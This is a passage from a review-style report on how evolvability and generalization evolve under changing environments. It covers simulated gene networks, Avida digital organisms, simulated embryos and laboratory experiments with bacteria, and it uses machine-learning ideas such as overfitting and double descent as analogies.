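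A majority function is true when at least half of its inputs are true. When all input combinations are equally likely, a constant answer can't pass the test for a majority function. Under that distribution, majority functions evolved in every run with 30 inputs and in 60% of runs with 50. When the researchers prohibited neutral mutations, no run with 20 or more inputs succeeded, which supports the idea that lineages need neutral drift. Under a distribution that made most inputs false, majority functions evolved in only 20% of runs. They always evolved when each input was true three quarters of the time, but the constant answer "true" would then pass the test at every size tried except 5 inputs.

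### Selection against needless complexity

Learning theory has several explanations of why a system would perform well on cases it hasn't met. One is a penalty on connections, such as the L1 penalty that removed accidental correlations in the gene networks of Kouvaris and colleagues. In *Fitness and Overfitness*, Rappeport and Nitzan (2025) argue that selection can favor the right amount of complexity even when complexity isn't penalized.

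They begin with the replicator equation, a standard model of selection without mutation:

new frequency of a type ∝ old frequency × fitness.

Bayes' rule for updating beliefs has the same form:

new probability of a hypothesis ∝ old probability × probability that the hypothesis gave to the evidence.

Types correspond to hypotheses, and fitness to how well a hypothesis predicted the latest evidence. After many generations, a type's frequency depends on the product of all its past fitnesses, so the frequencies summarize all past environments without recording each one. For example, a type whose fitness alternates between 2 and 0.4 has an average fitness of 1.2, but it shrinks by a fifth every two generations, and a type with a constant fitness of 1 will replace it.

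In Rappeport and Nitzan's model, each type is a function that turns three environmental cues, such as temperature, into three traits. The simplest version multiplies the cues by a 3 × 3 table of numbers, and the type's complexity is the number of entries allowed to be nonzero. The ideal response is given by a table of the same kind, and the complexity of that table is the complexity of the environment. In each generation the population receives random cues, and a type's fitness is lower the further its response is from the ideal one. Random noise also shifts the ideal response in ways that can't be predicted from the cues.

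Rappeport and Nitzan randomly generated 2,000 types at each level of complexity and applied selection for 1,000 generations. The fittest type in any one generation usually belonged to the most complex class, but the class that eventually took over was typically the one whose complexity matched the environment's. Types in the most complex class did well in one generation because they happened to fit its cues and noise, then did worse in the next. Rappeport and Nitzan call this overfitness.

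They express the effect as

growth of a class = fitness of its best member × Occam factor.

The Occam factor is the best member's share of its class before selection, divided by its share afterward. A class's growth equals its best member's fitness times this factor. If the best member has a fitness of 1.2 and its share doubles from 2% to 4%, the Occam factor is ½ and the class grows by a factor of 0.6. The equation is true by definition, since a class's growth is the average fitness of its members, but it is useful because it shows where overly complex classes lose. Their best member changes each generation, so they keep shifting toward types that soon stop being good.

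Simple classes did best at the start, before selection had improved the complex ones. This early advantage returned whenever the researchers replaced the ideal response with an unrelated one, and it became permanent if they did so often enough. Frequent change therefore selected for types simpler than the environment. The trends were similar for polynomials and small neural networks, although in the networks the selected complexity no longer matched the environment's exactly.

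This is good evidence that selection can resist overfitting without a penalty on complexity, but the model explains only part of what happened in the circuits. In the model, all the types exist from the beginning and there is no mutation, so selection has no phenotypic neighborhoods to shape. The unseen cases are new cues, but the ideal function stays the same. When that function changes, the new one shares only its complexity with the old one, so there is no goal language for a lineage to learn. Parter and colleagues' varying goals also had the opposite effect on size, usually producing circuits with a few more gates than necessary.

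### Individuals that meet different conditions

Ferretti, Kardar and Murugan (2025), in *Learning to generalize in evolution through annealed population heterogeneity*, look for generalization in a population whose members face different conditions at the same time. "Annealed" means that every individual draws a new microenvironment at random in each generation, independently of its parents and neighbors. The motivating example is antibody evolution, in which antibody-producing cells meet different fragments of viruses, and an antibody that binds to a feature shared by many strains may also work against a future strain.

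Each genotype a then has an average fitness f_a over the microenvironments and a variance V_a, which measures how much its fitness differs between them. When fitness differences and mutation rates are small, its relative growth per generation, ignoring mutation and chance, is approximately

(f_a − f)/f − (V_a − V)/(N f²),

where f and V are the averages over the population and N is the number of individuals. Reliable genotypes have an advantage, but a tiny one. With an average fitness of 1 and a population of 128, a genotype whose variance is 0.25 below the average gains about 0.2% per generation. If the whole population faced the same microenvironment in each generation, as in the replicator model, the gain would be about 12%. Independent draws let good and bad luck cancel out across a genotype's many carriers.

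The effect was nevertheless large in the simulations. Each genotype had eight positions, four of which responded to features that were the same in all microenvironments and four to features that varied. The genotype with the highest average fitness relied on variable features, so its fitness also varied the most. Unreliable specialists like this one dominated a population of 128 that evolved on the average of all the landscapes. When individuals drew their own microenvironments, more reliable genotypes with a somewhat lower average fitness also dominated the population for long periods.

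Ferretti and colleagues explain this by differences in random fluctuation. Variation in fitness makes a population behave as if it were smaller, with an effective size of about

N/(1 + V/f²).

With an average fitness of 1 and a variance of 0.25, a population of 128 fluctuates as much as one of 102. A population of unreliable genotypes therefore fluctuates more and is more likely to drift away from its current composition. Once it consists of reliable genotypes, it fluctuates less and tends to stay. The effect requires several compositions with nearly equal average fitness and no deep valleys between them. It was strongest at around 100 individuals and fades in large populations.

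Ferretti and colleagues' introductory example also shows a weakness in preferring genotypes with low variance. Two past environments have average features (2, 5, 0, 0) and (2, 0, 5, 0), and a future one has (2, 0, 0, 5). A genotype that uses only the constant first feature scores 2 in all three. One that uses only the second feature scores 5 and 0 in the past environments, so its high variance shows that it is unreliable. But a genotype that uses the second and third features equally, with the same total strength, scores about 3.5 in both past environments and 0 in the future one. Its past scores are higher than those of the first genotype and just as steady. Variance can therefore be used to detect an unreliable feature only if past conditions varied enough to expose it.

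The researchers measured generalization by how much a genotype relied on the constant features, and their model is built so that this score rises as variance falls. They did not test how fast populations adapted to a new goal. A genotype that already works in a new environment has less need to adapt, which is valuable but is not the same as having useful mutants. The mechanism also can't account for the 2008 results, because all the circuits and RNA molecules in a population faced the same goal.

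### Frank's argument from double descent

In *Generalization as the great leap in evolvability* (2026), Steven Frank, an evolutionary biologist at the University of California, Irvine, proposes that lineages with more complex gene regulation should generalize better, and that this may have been a major driving force in the history of life. The theories described so far instead treat excess complexity as a danger.

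His evidence comes from machine learning. As a model gains adjustable parameters, its error on new data first falls, because the model can capture more of the real pattern, and then rises as the model begins to memorize accidents of the training data. The error peaks near the interpolation threshold, where there are just enough parameters to fit the training data exactly. In still larger models the error often falls again, although classical statistics would predict no improvement. Researchers call this pattern double descent. A large model can show the same sequence as its training continues.

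Frank draws on three explanations. First, essentially one setting of the parameters fits the data at the threshold, but many do far beyond it. Among these, simple, smooth solutions occupy larger regions of the space of settings, so learning is more likely to reach them. Second, spare parameters help a system separate noise from the real pattern. Third, they spread the remaining errors over many directions, so a new case that differs from past ones in one direction is exposed to only part of the error.

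Frank treats regulatory connections as the parameters, past environments as the training data and selection as the learning algorithm. He predicts that yeast generalize more than bacteria, and multicellular organisms more than single cells. He also expects older regulatory circuits to generalize better than recent ones, which may still be in the memorizing phase. He thinks features such as weak linkage, which Gerhart and Kirschner emphasized, may be important for evolvability but are not the main cause of generalization. The article presents no new data or simulations.

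Much of the machine-learning evidence comes from gradient-based training, which calculates the direction in which each parameter should change. Mutation and selection may choose differently among solutions that fit equally well. Suppose a circuit's response is

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂,

and the only input its lineage has met is x₁ = x₂ = 1, for which the ideal response is 2. Any two weights that add up to 2 are perfect. Gradient descent that starts with both weights at zero changes them equally and stops at 1 and 1. A lineage might arrive at the same place, but neutral mutations could later carry it to 5 and −3 without any loss of fitness. If the next environment presents x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the weights found by gradient descent give a response of 1, and the lineage's weights give 5. Extra parameters add more directions in which it can drift. A cost on strong interactions would pull the weights back toward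 1 and 1, so evolution may need a penalty to get a preference that gradient descent has from the start.

The argument about large regions carries over better, because random mutation is also more likely to find solutions that many genotypes produce. But common solutions don't always generalize. The tangled circuits that evolved under a fixed goal are far more common than modular ones, yet they adapted more slowly to related goals.

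The gene networks of Kouvaris and colleagues offer a rough check on Frank's theory. They had 16 traits and therefore 256 possible interactions, but evolved under three targets that contained only 48 signs in total. By this crude count they were well beyond the interpolation threshold. With no penalty on connections and no noise, their test error fell and then rose, and the researchers reported no second fall. This suggests that having more parameters than data is not enough to bring test error back down. It doesn't refute Frank, since nobody has established how to count data in such a system, and a much larger network or a longer run might behave differently.

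Frank's argument also concerns generalization in the machine-learning sense, in which a circuit responds well to a new signal without further mutation, whereas Parter and colleagues' populations had to mutate to meet a new goal. Showing that a large regulatory network also has better mutants would take a further argument.

### Whether large networks and parsimony conflict

Parsimony can mean few parameters or a simple response. Frank favors many parameters partly because he expects them to lead to simple responses, so he rejects parsimony only in the first sense. The L1 cost is partly compatible with both views. It left all 256 interactions available in the gene networks and removed only those that the past targets supported weakly. A large regulatory system with many possible connections but few strong ones might benefit from both size and sparseness.

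Rappeport and Nitzan's results don't contradict Frank either. Their most complex linear types had nine parameters and were selected on 1,000 sets of cues, so the model never reached the regime where error could fall a second time.

Researchers still disagree about whether network size alone is enough for generalization. Frank attributes generalization to the number of regulatory dimensions and thinks that biology penalizes complexity only weakly. In the gene networks of Kouvaris and colleagues, the number of possible interactions stayed fixed, and the difference in generalization came from the cost on connections. An experiment could separate the two factors by evolving gene networks of very different sizes under the same few targets, with and without this cost. Each network would then be tested on unseen targets inside and outside the class.

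Comparing species would be a much weaker test because multicellular organisms differ from bacteria in far more than regulation. For example, they usually have smaller populations, and in Ferretti and colleagues' model, population size alone can determine whether generalists prevail. Older circuits may also look more general because narrow ones disappeared when conditions changed.

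## Digital organisms and simulated development in changing environments

Like Parter and colleagues, Kouvaris and colleagues built their goals from ready-made modules. Other researchers have evolved gene networks, self-replicating programs and simulated embryos without designing modules into them. Changing environments often made these lineages adapt faster. But most of the experiments tested adaptation either to old goals or to goals with no particular relation to the old ones, so they provide little evidence about generalization within a goal language.

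### Gene networks that can't sense a change

In the 2008 model of Draghi and Wagner, an organism has two traits and two genes. Each gene is an arrow on a plane, and the phenotype is the point reached by following one arrow and then the other. Mutations often change an arrow's length but rarely its direction. The best phenotype jumped to a random point every 1,000 generations, and over a million generations the arrows tended to be at a wide angle to each other. At a wide angle, changes in length can move the phenotype in any direction, whereas if both arrows lie along the same line, they can move it only along that line. This tendency toward wide angles did not appear when the best phenotype stayed the same.

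Nearly every optimum was new to the lineage, so this model concerns unseen goals. But the optima had nothing in common except that they lay in the same region, and the favored design helps adaptation in every direction. The lineage became more adaptable in general, without a higher mutation rate.

Draghi and Wagner (2009), in *The evolutionary dynamics of evolvability in a gene network model*, simulated networks of four genes that switch one another on or off, with 16 possible phenotypes. The optimal phenotype changed every 100 generations for 64 periods. To measure evolvability, they filled a population with copies of one genotype, let it evolve for 25 generations toward each of the 15 other phenotypes, and calculated how much of the distance to the target it covered. For example, a population that starts with three genes wrong and ends with an average of 1.5 wrong has covered half the distance.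 Evolvability rose over the 64 periods, with or without recombination, but not when the optimum stayed fixed.

This score averages over all 15 phenotypes, so it mixes old targets with unseen ones. If the program drew each new optimum at random, a lineage would have met nearly all 16 phenotypes by the end, leaving almost no unseen ones to test.

In *Evolution of Evolvability in Gene Regulatory Networks*, Crombach and Hogeweg (2008) measured only how populations returned to old targets. The target alternated between two patterns of activity across 20 genes, and nine genes differed between the patterns. Mutations could duplicate or delete whole genes or change the connections between them. The networks had no information about which target was current, so they could adapt to a switch only through mutation.

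All 15 populations became more evolvable. In 11 of them, duplicating or deleting one particular gene could flip the network from one target to the other. Crombach and Hogeweg call such a gene an evolutionary sensor. In one case, a network lost one of its two copies of the gene. Most of the genes it regulated had enough other inputs to stay as they were, but one was no longer sufficiently repressed and switched on. The change spread through the network, and within four steps five genes had switched on and four had switched off, which was exactly the difference between the two targets.

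Nobody designed this genetic trigger, which resembles the reversible DNA changes that some bacteria use to switch phenotype. Most mutations still had no effect, so the networks lost little robustness by being ready for the other target.

### Tolerance, plasticity and evolvability

Researchers use "adaptability" for three different results. A generalist phenotype is adequate in many environments without changing. Phenotypic plasticity lets one genotype produce different phenotypes in different environments, within an individual's lifetime. Evolvability can be observed only over generations.

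Where wet and dry periods alternate, a generalist plant might have medium leaves that work tolerably in both. A plastic plant might grow large leaves in wet soil and small leaves in dry soil. A lineage with fixed large leaves would suffer when the soil dries, but it is evolvable if mutations that produce small leaves are common enough for it to recover quickly.

An experimenter can tell generalism, plasticity and evolvability apart by moving one genotype to the other environment and preventing mutation. A genotype whose fitness stays high is a generalist if its phenotype stays the same and plastic if its phenotype changes. If fitness falls and recovers only once mutation is allowed again, the recovery comes from evolvability.

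Published papers don't always use these terms as this report does. *Plasticity and Evolvability Under Environmental Variability* (Nisioti and Moulin-Frier, 2022) gives each simulated organism a bell-shaped curve of fitness across environmental conditions. It uses "plasticity" for the curve's width and "evolvability" for the mutation rate. Doubling the width halves the peak fitness. In this report's terms, the width measures how much of a generalist the organism is. The paper's finding that broad tolerance can persist in a stable environment with many poor habitats is therefore not about development or the direction of mutations.

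*Evolution of evolvability and phenotypic plasticity in virtual cells* (Cuypers, Rutten and Hogeweg, 2017) describes simulated cells in which both plasticity and evolvability could evolve. The cells had to keep the internal levels of two molecules constant, and they could sense those levels and adjust gene activity. When the environment changed drastically every 1,000 generations, successful lineages came to need fewer mutations to recover. When it changed much more often, lineages evolved regulation that kept them fit without new mutations, though this took far longer.

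Cuypers and colleagues also tested cells that had already evolved this regulation in environments the cells had never met. They changed three conditions at once: how fast the resource leaked through the membrane, how fast proteins decayed, and how much of the energy carrier the cell made from the resource. Fitness dropped almost to zero, but within 1,000 generations 83% of populations had recovered in one new environment and 86% in another. They regained the regulation much faster than the original cells had evolved it.

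The old and new environments shared a great deal of structure, since the cells had to hold the same two molecules at the same levels. The comparison was with evolution from scratch, so the advantage may simply have come from keeping machinery that still mostly worked. Later results fit this explanation. As the environment kept switching, lineages that had failed to recover in one period recovered in the next only 55% of the time, compared with 93% for the others. Cuypers and colleagues suggest that the failing lineages had lost the regulatory machinery. They excluded lineages that failed when they measured the improvement in recovery time, so that improvement describes only the successful ones.

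Plasticity may affect evolvability. In a gene-network model by Draghi and Whitlock (2012), populations that evolved plasticity tended to produce more variation by mutation. Van Gestel and Weissing (2016), in *Regulatory mechanisms link phenotypic plasticity to evolvability*, simulated the networks by which bacteria decide when to form spores. Different lineages evolved different networks, each already suited to a different set of conditions it had never met.

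### Programs that copy themselves

Avida is a platform for experiments on evolving computer programs. Each program's genome is a list of instructions, which the program copies one at a time, sometimes with errors. The copy goes to a random place in a limited world, where it overwrites any program already there. Programs that perform certain logic tasks receive more processor time and so copy themselves faster. Performing AND, for example, takes at least nine instructions in the right order.

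*The genotype-phenotype map of an evolving digital organism* (Fortuna, Zaman and colleagues, 2017) examines digital organisms in which no designer assigned parts of the genome to tasks. The 10¹⁴¹ possible programs produce only 512 phenotypes.

Kumawat, Lalejini and colleagues (2024) used six tasks and two environments, A and B, in *Evolution takes multiple paths to evolvability when facing environmental change*. Each environment doubled an organism's processor time for performing any of three tasks and multiplied it by 0.8 for performing any of the other three. The tasks rewarded in A included NOT and AND, and those rewarded in B included NAND.

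If these factors multiply, a program that performs only the three tasks rewarded in A receives 8 times the basic processor time in A and about half the basic time in B. A program that performs all six tasks receives about 4 times the basic time in both. Generalists were therefore at a large disadvantage, as the researchers intended. The programs in the experiment by Kumawat and colleagues also couldn't sense which environment they were in, so a lineage could follow a switch only by mutating. The results therefore concern evolvability, although Avida also allows plasticity. *The phenotypic plasticity of an evolving digital organism* (Fortuna, 2022) reports that the environment can change which of a program's instructions run.

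The study used six treatments with 20 populations each. Two kept environment A or B constant, three alternated between A and B about every 3, 30 or 300 generations, and one rewarded a new random set of tasks about every 30 generations. Each world held up to 22,500 programs, and evolution lasted about 30,000 generations. In the first experiments, the mutation rate was fixed at one error per 1,000 copied instructions, or about one mutation in every ten offspring.

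The researchers then took the most common genotype from each population and created every mutant with one or two mutations. With 100 positions and 26 possible instructions at each, each genotype has 2,500 single mutants and about 3.1 million double mutants. They counted the "alternate" mutants, which had exactly the ideal phenotype for the other environment.

| Treatment | Median number of alternate mutants | Rough wait for one to appear |
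|---|---|---|
| Constant A | 1 | 30,000 generations |
| Random tasks, every 30 generations | 16 | 1,900 generations |
| Alternation every 300 generations | 4,556 | 7 generations |
| Alternation every 30 generations | 45,803 | less than 1 generation |

The waiting times are calculated from the reported population size and mutation rate, on the assumption that the whole population has this genotype and that the mutant needs two new mutations in the same offspring. If one mutation is enough, the wait is shorter.

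The actual lineages responded as quickly as these figures suggest. When the environment switched every 30 generations, the successful lineage typically had the right phenotype about a third of a generation after a switch, so the mutant must often have been present already or have arisen almost at once. The same response took about two generations when the environment switched every 300 generations. The best results came at an intermediate rate of change, as they did in the gene networks of Kouvaris and colleagues.

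The low count in the random treatment is harder to interpret. The environments in that treatment could reward any of 64 sets of tasks, but the researchers looked only for the ideal phenotype for B. These lineages might have had many mutants suited to other sets.

### Better-directed variation and more mutation

The mutants also reflected which tasks had gone together in the past. Kumawat and colleagues measured this for each pair of tasks with

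PMI = log₂[P(x, y) / (p(x) × p(y))],

where p(x) and p(y) are the shares of double mutants that perform each task and P(x, y) is the share that perform both. If 10% perform NOT and 10% perform AND, chance alone would put both in 1% of the mutants. If 4% perform both, the PMI is log₂ 4, or 2. The researchers rescaled each value to lie between −1 and 1, then added the values for pairs rewarded together and subtracted those for pairs rewarded in opposite environments. With 15 pairs, the highest possible total is 15.

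The median total was 10.3 after alternation every 30 generations and 3.4 in constant A. Some of this difference is trivial, because a mutant that keeps its parent's phenotype performs all three currently rewarded tasks together. Without the mutants that were ideal for the final environment, the totals still differed, at 3.6 and −0.4.

In further experiments, each offspring inherited its parent's mutation rate with a small random change, so the rate itself could evolve. From a starting rate of 0.001, the median fell to about 0.000007 in constant A but stayed near 0.0009 when the environment alternated every 30 generations. From a starting rate of 0.0001, it fell to 0.000016 in constant A and rose to 0.00019 under alternation. The study's "higher" mutation rates are therefore higher than those in constant environments, but not always higher than the starting rate.

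To test whether the two changes help in different ways, Kumawat and colleagues moved evolved genotypes into an environment that rewarded 127 tasks, none of them among the original six, and let them evolve for another 30,000 generations. Genotypes from the fixed-rate experiments showed no significant difference between treatments, so having many mutants suited to A and B did not help with the new tasks.

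Genotypes with evolved mutation rates did differ in how many new tasks their descendants acquired. The median was about 42 for genotypes from the 30-generation alternation, compared with 30 for the original ancestor and 18 for genotypes from the 3-generation alternation. When the researchers gave the evolved mutation rates to genotypes from the fixed-rate experiments, the differences between treatments reappeared. When they gave all the genotypes from the evolving-rate experiments the original rate of 0.001, no significant difference remained.

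These swaps are strong evidence that the advantage on new tasks came from more mutation, and that better-directed variation helped only with the return to A or B. Memory and a general rise in adaptability therefore evolved together in this experiment. The two could respond differently to sexual reproduction, which Avida's programs lacked. Draghi and Wagner point out in their 2008 article that recombination can separate a gene that raises the mutation rate from the useful mutations it helped to produce. Recombination is less able to separate a change in development from a mutation that works only with that change.

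The experiment doesn't show that generalization failed, because the 127 tasks were not new combinations of the old ones. In this respect they resemble the random goals that Parter and colleagues used as a control. A goal closer to a new combination would reward tasks from both environments, such as NOT together with NAND. Such a goal might even be harder for lineages from the alternating treatments, since tasks from opposite environments occurred together in the mutants less often than chance would predict. Kumawat and colleagues placed evolved genotypes in the random treatment, where such mixtures occur, but the main text reports only that lineages from the 30-generation alternation adapted faster across different rates of change.

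### Simulated embryos and 105 pairs of targets

Most experiments on changing goals use one pair or a small set of targets, so their results might depend on the targets chosen. In *The variability of evolvability* (December 2025), Csenge Petak of the University of Vermont and colleagues compared 105 pairs of targets under the same conditions.

Each simulated embryo was a ring of 22 cells that all contained the same gene network. A cell's genes influenced one another and received signals from the cells on either side. The researchers recorded the activity of one gene in every cell at every step of development, which gave a two-dimensional pattern. Fitness was the similarity between this pattern and a target.

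The targets came from cellular automata, rules that repeatedly update a row of cells. Each cell's next state, on or off, depends only on its own state and those of its two neighbors. Three cells can be in eight combinations of states, so there are 2⁸, or 256, possible rules. The two targets in a pair followed the same rule from different starting rows. The embryo began development from the current target's starting row, which gave it information about which environment it was in.

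Populations of 1,000 embryos evolved for 10,000 generations, and the target switched every 300. Other populations evolved under each target alone. Switching increased the average fitness that populations reached, but its effect on the best individual's fitness varied between pairs of targets. Sometimes evolution under one target left the population in a good position to adapt to the other. In other cases, such as rule 122, it led to a region where almost no mutation changed fitness under the new target.

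Petak and colleagues studied 15 pairs more closely, one for each rule they used, and measured the share of offspring that were fitter than their parent after a switch. This share rose for rules 54 and 30, where lineages could produce only one target at a time but became faster at switching by mutation. It fell for rules 50 and 70 because the same network evolved to develop both patterns without mutating. In many other cases, they found no evidence that evolvability had evolved.

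The switching interval, population size and mutation settings were the same throughout, so the selection regime alone could not predict the outcome. The number of active cells in the targets, their overlap and their difficulty did not explain the effect of switching on maximum fitness either. The spread in fitness among mutants of the best network, measured under the coming target just before the first switch, accounted for about half of the variation in this effect once the researchers had excluded rules 50 and 70. But they had already tried several other explanations, and this correlation rests on only 13 rules, so it needs confirmation on new landscapes.

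Embryos that evolved under switching targets were also more robust to mutation than those with a constant target. Parter and colleagues found the opposite in circuits and RNA. Petak and colleagues suggest that constant targets often left populations stuck on narrow fitness peaks, where most mutations do harm, and that switching moved them onto wider ones. The results may differ because Parter and colleagues compared populations that had already solved the same goal perfectly.

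### One developmental rule for two targets

Rule 50 shows how one mechanism can produce both targets. A cell turns on if it was off and at least one neighbor was on. Otherwise it is off. In a ring of six cells, with 1 for on and 0 for off, two starting rows develop as follows:

| Step | First starting row | Second starting row |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100000 | 110000 |
| 1 | 010001 | 001001 |
| 2 | 101010 | 110110 |
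| 3 | 010101 | 001001 |

The patterns look different, but an embryo whose network has acquired the rule will develop either one from the appropriate starting row. This is plasticity, because the embryo needs no mutation when the environment changes.

Rule 54 differs from rule 50 in only one of the eight combinations, where a cell that is on stays on if both its neighbors are off. Yet under rule 54 the populations evolved to switch by mutation. A small difference in what the targets require can therefore accompany a different kind of adaptability, even when the experimenter changes nothing else.

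Some of the plastic networks also developed the correct pattern from starting rows that their lineage had never encountered. The same rule generated all the targets, so the new environments shared structure with the old ones. Petak and colleagues suggest that these networks had come to approximate that rule. This is generalization in the machine-learning sense, not faster evolution toward a new goal.

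How far a network generalizes should depend on which parts of the rule its past targets tested. In the six-cell example, neither pattern contains three adjacent on cells. A network could develop both patterns perfectly and still respond wrongly to that combination, because selection had never tested that response. Starting rows that include untested combinations would show whether a network had acquired the whole rule or only the parts needed for past targets.

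The researchers could also test the lineages that switch by mutation. They could give networks from rules 54 and 30 a third starting row and measure how quickly the networks evolve the matching pattern. If these networks adapted faster than networks with a constant history, they would be generalizing in the way that Parter and colleagues reported. A target from an unrelated rule would be a suitable control.

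Such tests need not involve alternating targets. *Evolution of Networks for Body Plan Patterning* describes alternating between selection criteria as hardly realistic for development. Its simulations evolved bodies with six segments and then selected for nine, so the new target extended the old one. The study used this test to compare two types of network, but the same test could compare lineages with different histories.

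## Evidence from laboratory evolution and natural variation

Parter and colleagues wrote the goals for their simulated populations, so they could give a population any history they liked. A comparably direct test in living organisms would start lineages from one ancestor and divide them into three groups. The first would evolve in environments that keep recombining the same parts, the second in environments that change as often and are as difficult but share no parts, and the third in one constant environment. All three groups would then face environments that none had met, some built from the parts familiar to the first group and some not.

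For bacteria, each environment could pair a food with a stress. A lineage that has met glucose with salt, lactose with salt and glucose with acid has never met lactose with acid, which is a new-combination goal. Maltose with acid is a novel-module goal, and attack by a virus lies outside the structure altogether. Researchers would have to measure growth in each new environment before any new mutations could spread, to find out which lineages already tolerate it, and then measure how fast each lineage improves. They would also need the mutation rates. Compared with lineages from the constant environment, the structured lineages should adapt as follows:

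| Explanation | Old environments | Unseen, familiar parts | Unseen, unfamiliar parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory alone | Faster | No difference | No difference |
| Generalization from structure | Faster | Faster | No difference |
| General rise in adaptability | Faster | Faster | Faster |

Suitable histories are the easier half of this design to provide. Cooper and Lenski (2010), in *Experimental evolution with E. coli in diverse resource environments*, kept 42 populations for 2,000 generations in seven regimes that supplied glucose, maltose or lactose singly, or glucose in combination with one of the others. They tested whether varied environments make replicate populations diverge, not how those populations adapt to goals they have never met. Lambros, Pechuan-Jorge and colleagues (2021), in *Emerging Adaptive Strategies Under Temperature Fluctuations in a Laboratory Evolution Experiment*,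 exposed 24 populations of *E. coli* to periodic and other swings between 15 and 43°C. Even the regular swings don't make a suitable history, because a temperature has no parts to recombine.

### Bacteria forced to switch between two forms

*Experimental evolution of evolvability* (Barnett, Meister and Rainey, 2025) is the best demonstration that evolvability can evolve in a living organism. The experiment used the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, which can mutate between two forms when it grows in still broth. One form overproduces cellulose and builds a mat at the surface, where there is oxygen. Once the mat exists, mutants that make no cellulose can live in it. These mutants use up the oxygen below the surface, which favors mat-builders again.

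The researchers started each culture from a single cell's descendants, all of one form, and looked for colonies of the other form after six days (for the loss of cellulose) or three days (for its return). They used one such colony to start the next culture. A lineage therefore couldn't carry over a few cells of the other form and had to switch through a new mutation each time. If it failed, it went extinct, and a copy of a randomly chosen surviving lineage took its place. Without these replacements, all four groups of eight lineages would have died out early.

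One group went extinct at the 48th switch. In two others, the lineages that took over had lost a DNA-repair gene, which raised the mutation rate across the whole genome about 300-fold in one group and about 350-fold in the other. In the fourth group, which completed 80 switches, the overall mutation rate didn't change, but one short stretch of DNA became far more prone to mutation.

That stretch lies in a gene whose protein breaks down a signaling molecule that turns on cellulose production. Disabling the gene therefore produces a mat-builder, and repairing it reverses the change. The sequence GGTGCCCGGTG, near the start of the gene, contains GGTG twice. If the two DNA strands separate and then pair up again out of register, the cell can copy the seven letters GGTGCCC an extra time. Cells read genes three letters at a time, so seven extra letters change how everything after them is read and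 disable the protein. Deleting the extra copy repairs the gene, as does adding two more, because three extra copies make 21 letters, a multiple of three.

Each additional copy gives the strands more ways to pair out of register. With one extra copy, the rate of such mutations in this gene was about 450 times the ancestor's, and with five it was more than 10,000 times. Lineages that inherited the first duplication were about five times as likely to survive the next switch as lineages that had inherited another mutation, though this estimate is quite uncertain (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 12.9). Once changes in the repeat were causing the switches, the share of lineages lost per switch fell from 26% to 10%.

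The repeat became so unstable through a series of steps, none of which required selection for evolvability. Before the repeat took over, the gene had acquired 24 mutations, each of which had spread because it produced the form then required. Some weakened the protein, and others compensated by making the cell transcribe the gene more often, until transcription was 30 times the ancestral level. Heavy transcription makes DNA more prone to mutation, and the rate of these shifts tripled before the gene had any extra copy. Selection for the required form thus created differences in evolvability between lineages, and selection among lineages then acted on those differences. Li, Majic and Westmann (2026), in the review *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory*, take the experiment as proof that evolvability is not just a by-product. That conclusion is fair for the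 later refinement of the repeat, but the steps that made it unstable look like by-products of ordinary selection.

This is a very clear example of memory. The lineage had gone through both phenotypes dozens of times, and the repeat switches it between them, as the genetic triggers do in the simulated circuits.

Barnett and colleagues tested the evolved bacteria under a new schedule, but with the same two target forms. They founded 32 lineages from a genotype with one extra copy of the repeat, made the populations 30 times smaller and required a switch every 24 hours. Most lineages made the first switch by losing the extra copy, and all of these failed to switch back in time. Lineages that had expanded the repeat survived. After ten switches, the survivors carried eight extra copies on average, and some had 16. The locus could therefore evolve further when the environment changed faster.

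A second result comes a little closer to showing adaptation beyond the two forms. When a change in the repeat caused the loss of cellulose, 19 of 91 switches came with additional mutations elsewhere, compared with 10 of 167 when another mutation caused it. Two of the additional mutations together raised the fitness of mat-builders by about 40%. Barnett and colleagues suggest that a lineage that switches early has more time to improve in other ways. This is plausible and would be a benefit of a mutable locus, but the lineages improved at living in the same broth. Changes in the repeat also became common only late in the experiment, so the comparison may reflect other differences between early and late lineages.

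The experiment had no lineages that evolved in a constant environment, and it did not test any lineage on a new target, either inside or outside a shared structure. Researchers could run part of the missing test by moving the experiment's four groups into an unrelated environment. The two groups with a high mutation rate across the genome might adapt faster there, as the digital organisms of Kumawat and colleagues did, while the group with the mutable repeat should have little advantage.

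Disease-causing bacteria carry many such loci, and the loci that let a lineage return to past states might also let it produce combinations it has never needed. Ten independent on-off loci allow 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations, though the lineage may have met only a few of them. Barnett and colleagues propose that this variety helps pathogens in new situations. One could test this in the laboratory by building two such loci into one strain, selecting for three of the four combinations and then requiring the fourth. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that their own regime, with its strict extinction and replacement, was contrived, but they think a pathogen may experience something similar when it is repeatedly reduced to a few survivors while evading an immune system.

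### Bacteria that coped with stresses they had never met

Karve and colleagues (2015), in *Escherichia coli populations in unpredictably fluctuating environments evolve to face novel stresses*, tested how bacteria that evolved under random change fare in environments they have never met. They grew *E. coli* in broth and changed its acidity, salt and hydrogen peroxide at random every day. After about 170 generations, the populations were no fitter than the controls under any of these three stresses, but they were significantly fitter in four new environments with no known connection to the first three.

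Sutirth Dey, who led the group, said in IISER Pune's *Learning to Survive* that the result was the opposite of what they had expected. Shraddha Karve told The Hindu that the result surprised them so much that they repeated the whole experiment, and they got the same result.

The pattern matches none of the rows in the table. A lineage with memory should do better in the old environments, and one that had learned their structure should do better in unseen mixtures of acid, salt and peroxide, but these populations improved only in environments other than these.

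The likely reason is that the evolved bacteria had become better at efflux, the use of energy to pump substances out of the cell. To see why this defense is so broad, suppose ten molecules of an antibiotic enter a cell every second and the pumps remove a tenth of those inside every second. The number inside settles at 100, where entry and removal balance. If the pumps remove a fifth per second instead, it settles at 50. This holds whatever the antibiotic does to the cell, as long as the pumps can carry it.

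Reusable subgoals would help in a different way from a better pump. A lineage that had acquired separate, adjustable responses to acid, salt and peroxide could combine them for a mixture it hadn't met, and it might replace one response without disturbing the others. It would have no particular advantage against an antibiotic, whereas a better pump helps there without any recombining because it works on many different poisons.

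Karve, Tiwary and colleagues (2016), in *Environmental fluctuations do not select for increased variation or population-based resistance*, then tested single cells from the same populations against four new stresses, the metals cobalt and zinc and the antibiotics norfloxacin and streptomycin. Across all four stresses combined, cells with the fluctuating history started dividing sooner and left more descendants than control cells. The difference in descendants was significant for each stress separately, except zinc. The advantage did not come from rare, unusually resistant cells. The populations also varied no more than the controls in their growth on 94 substrates.

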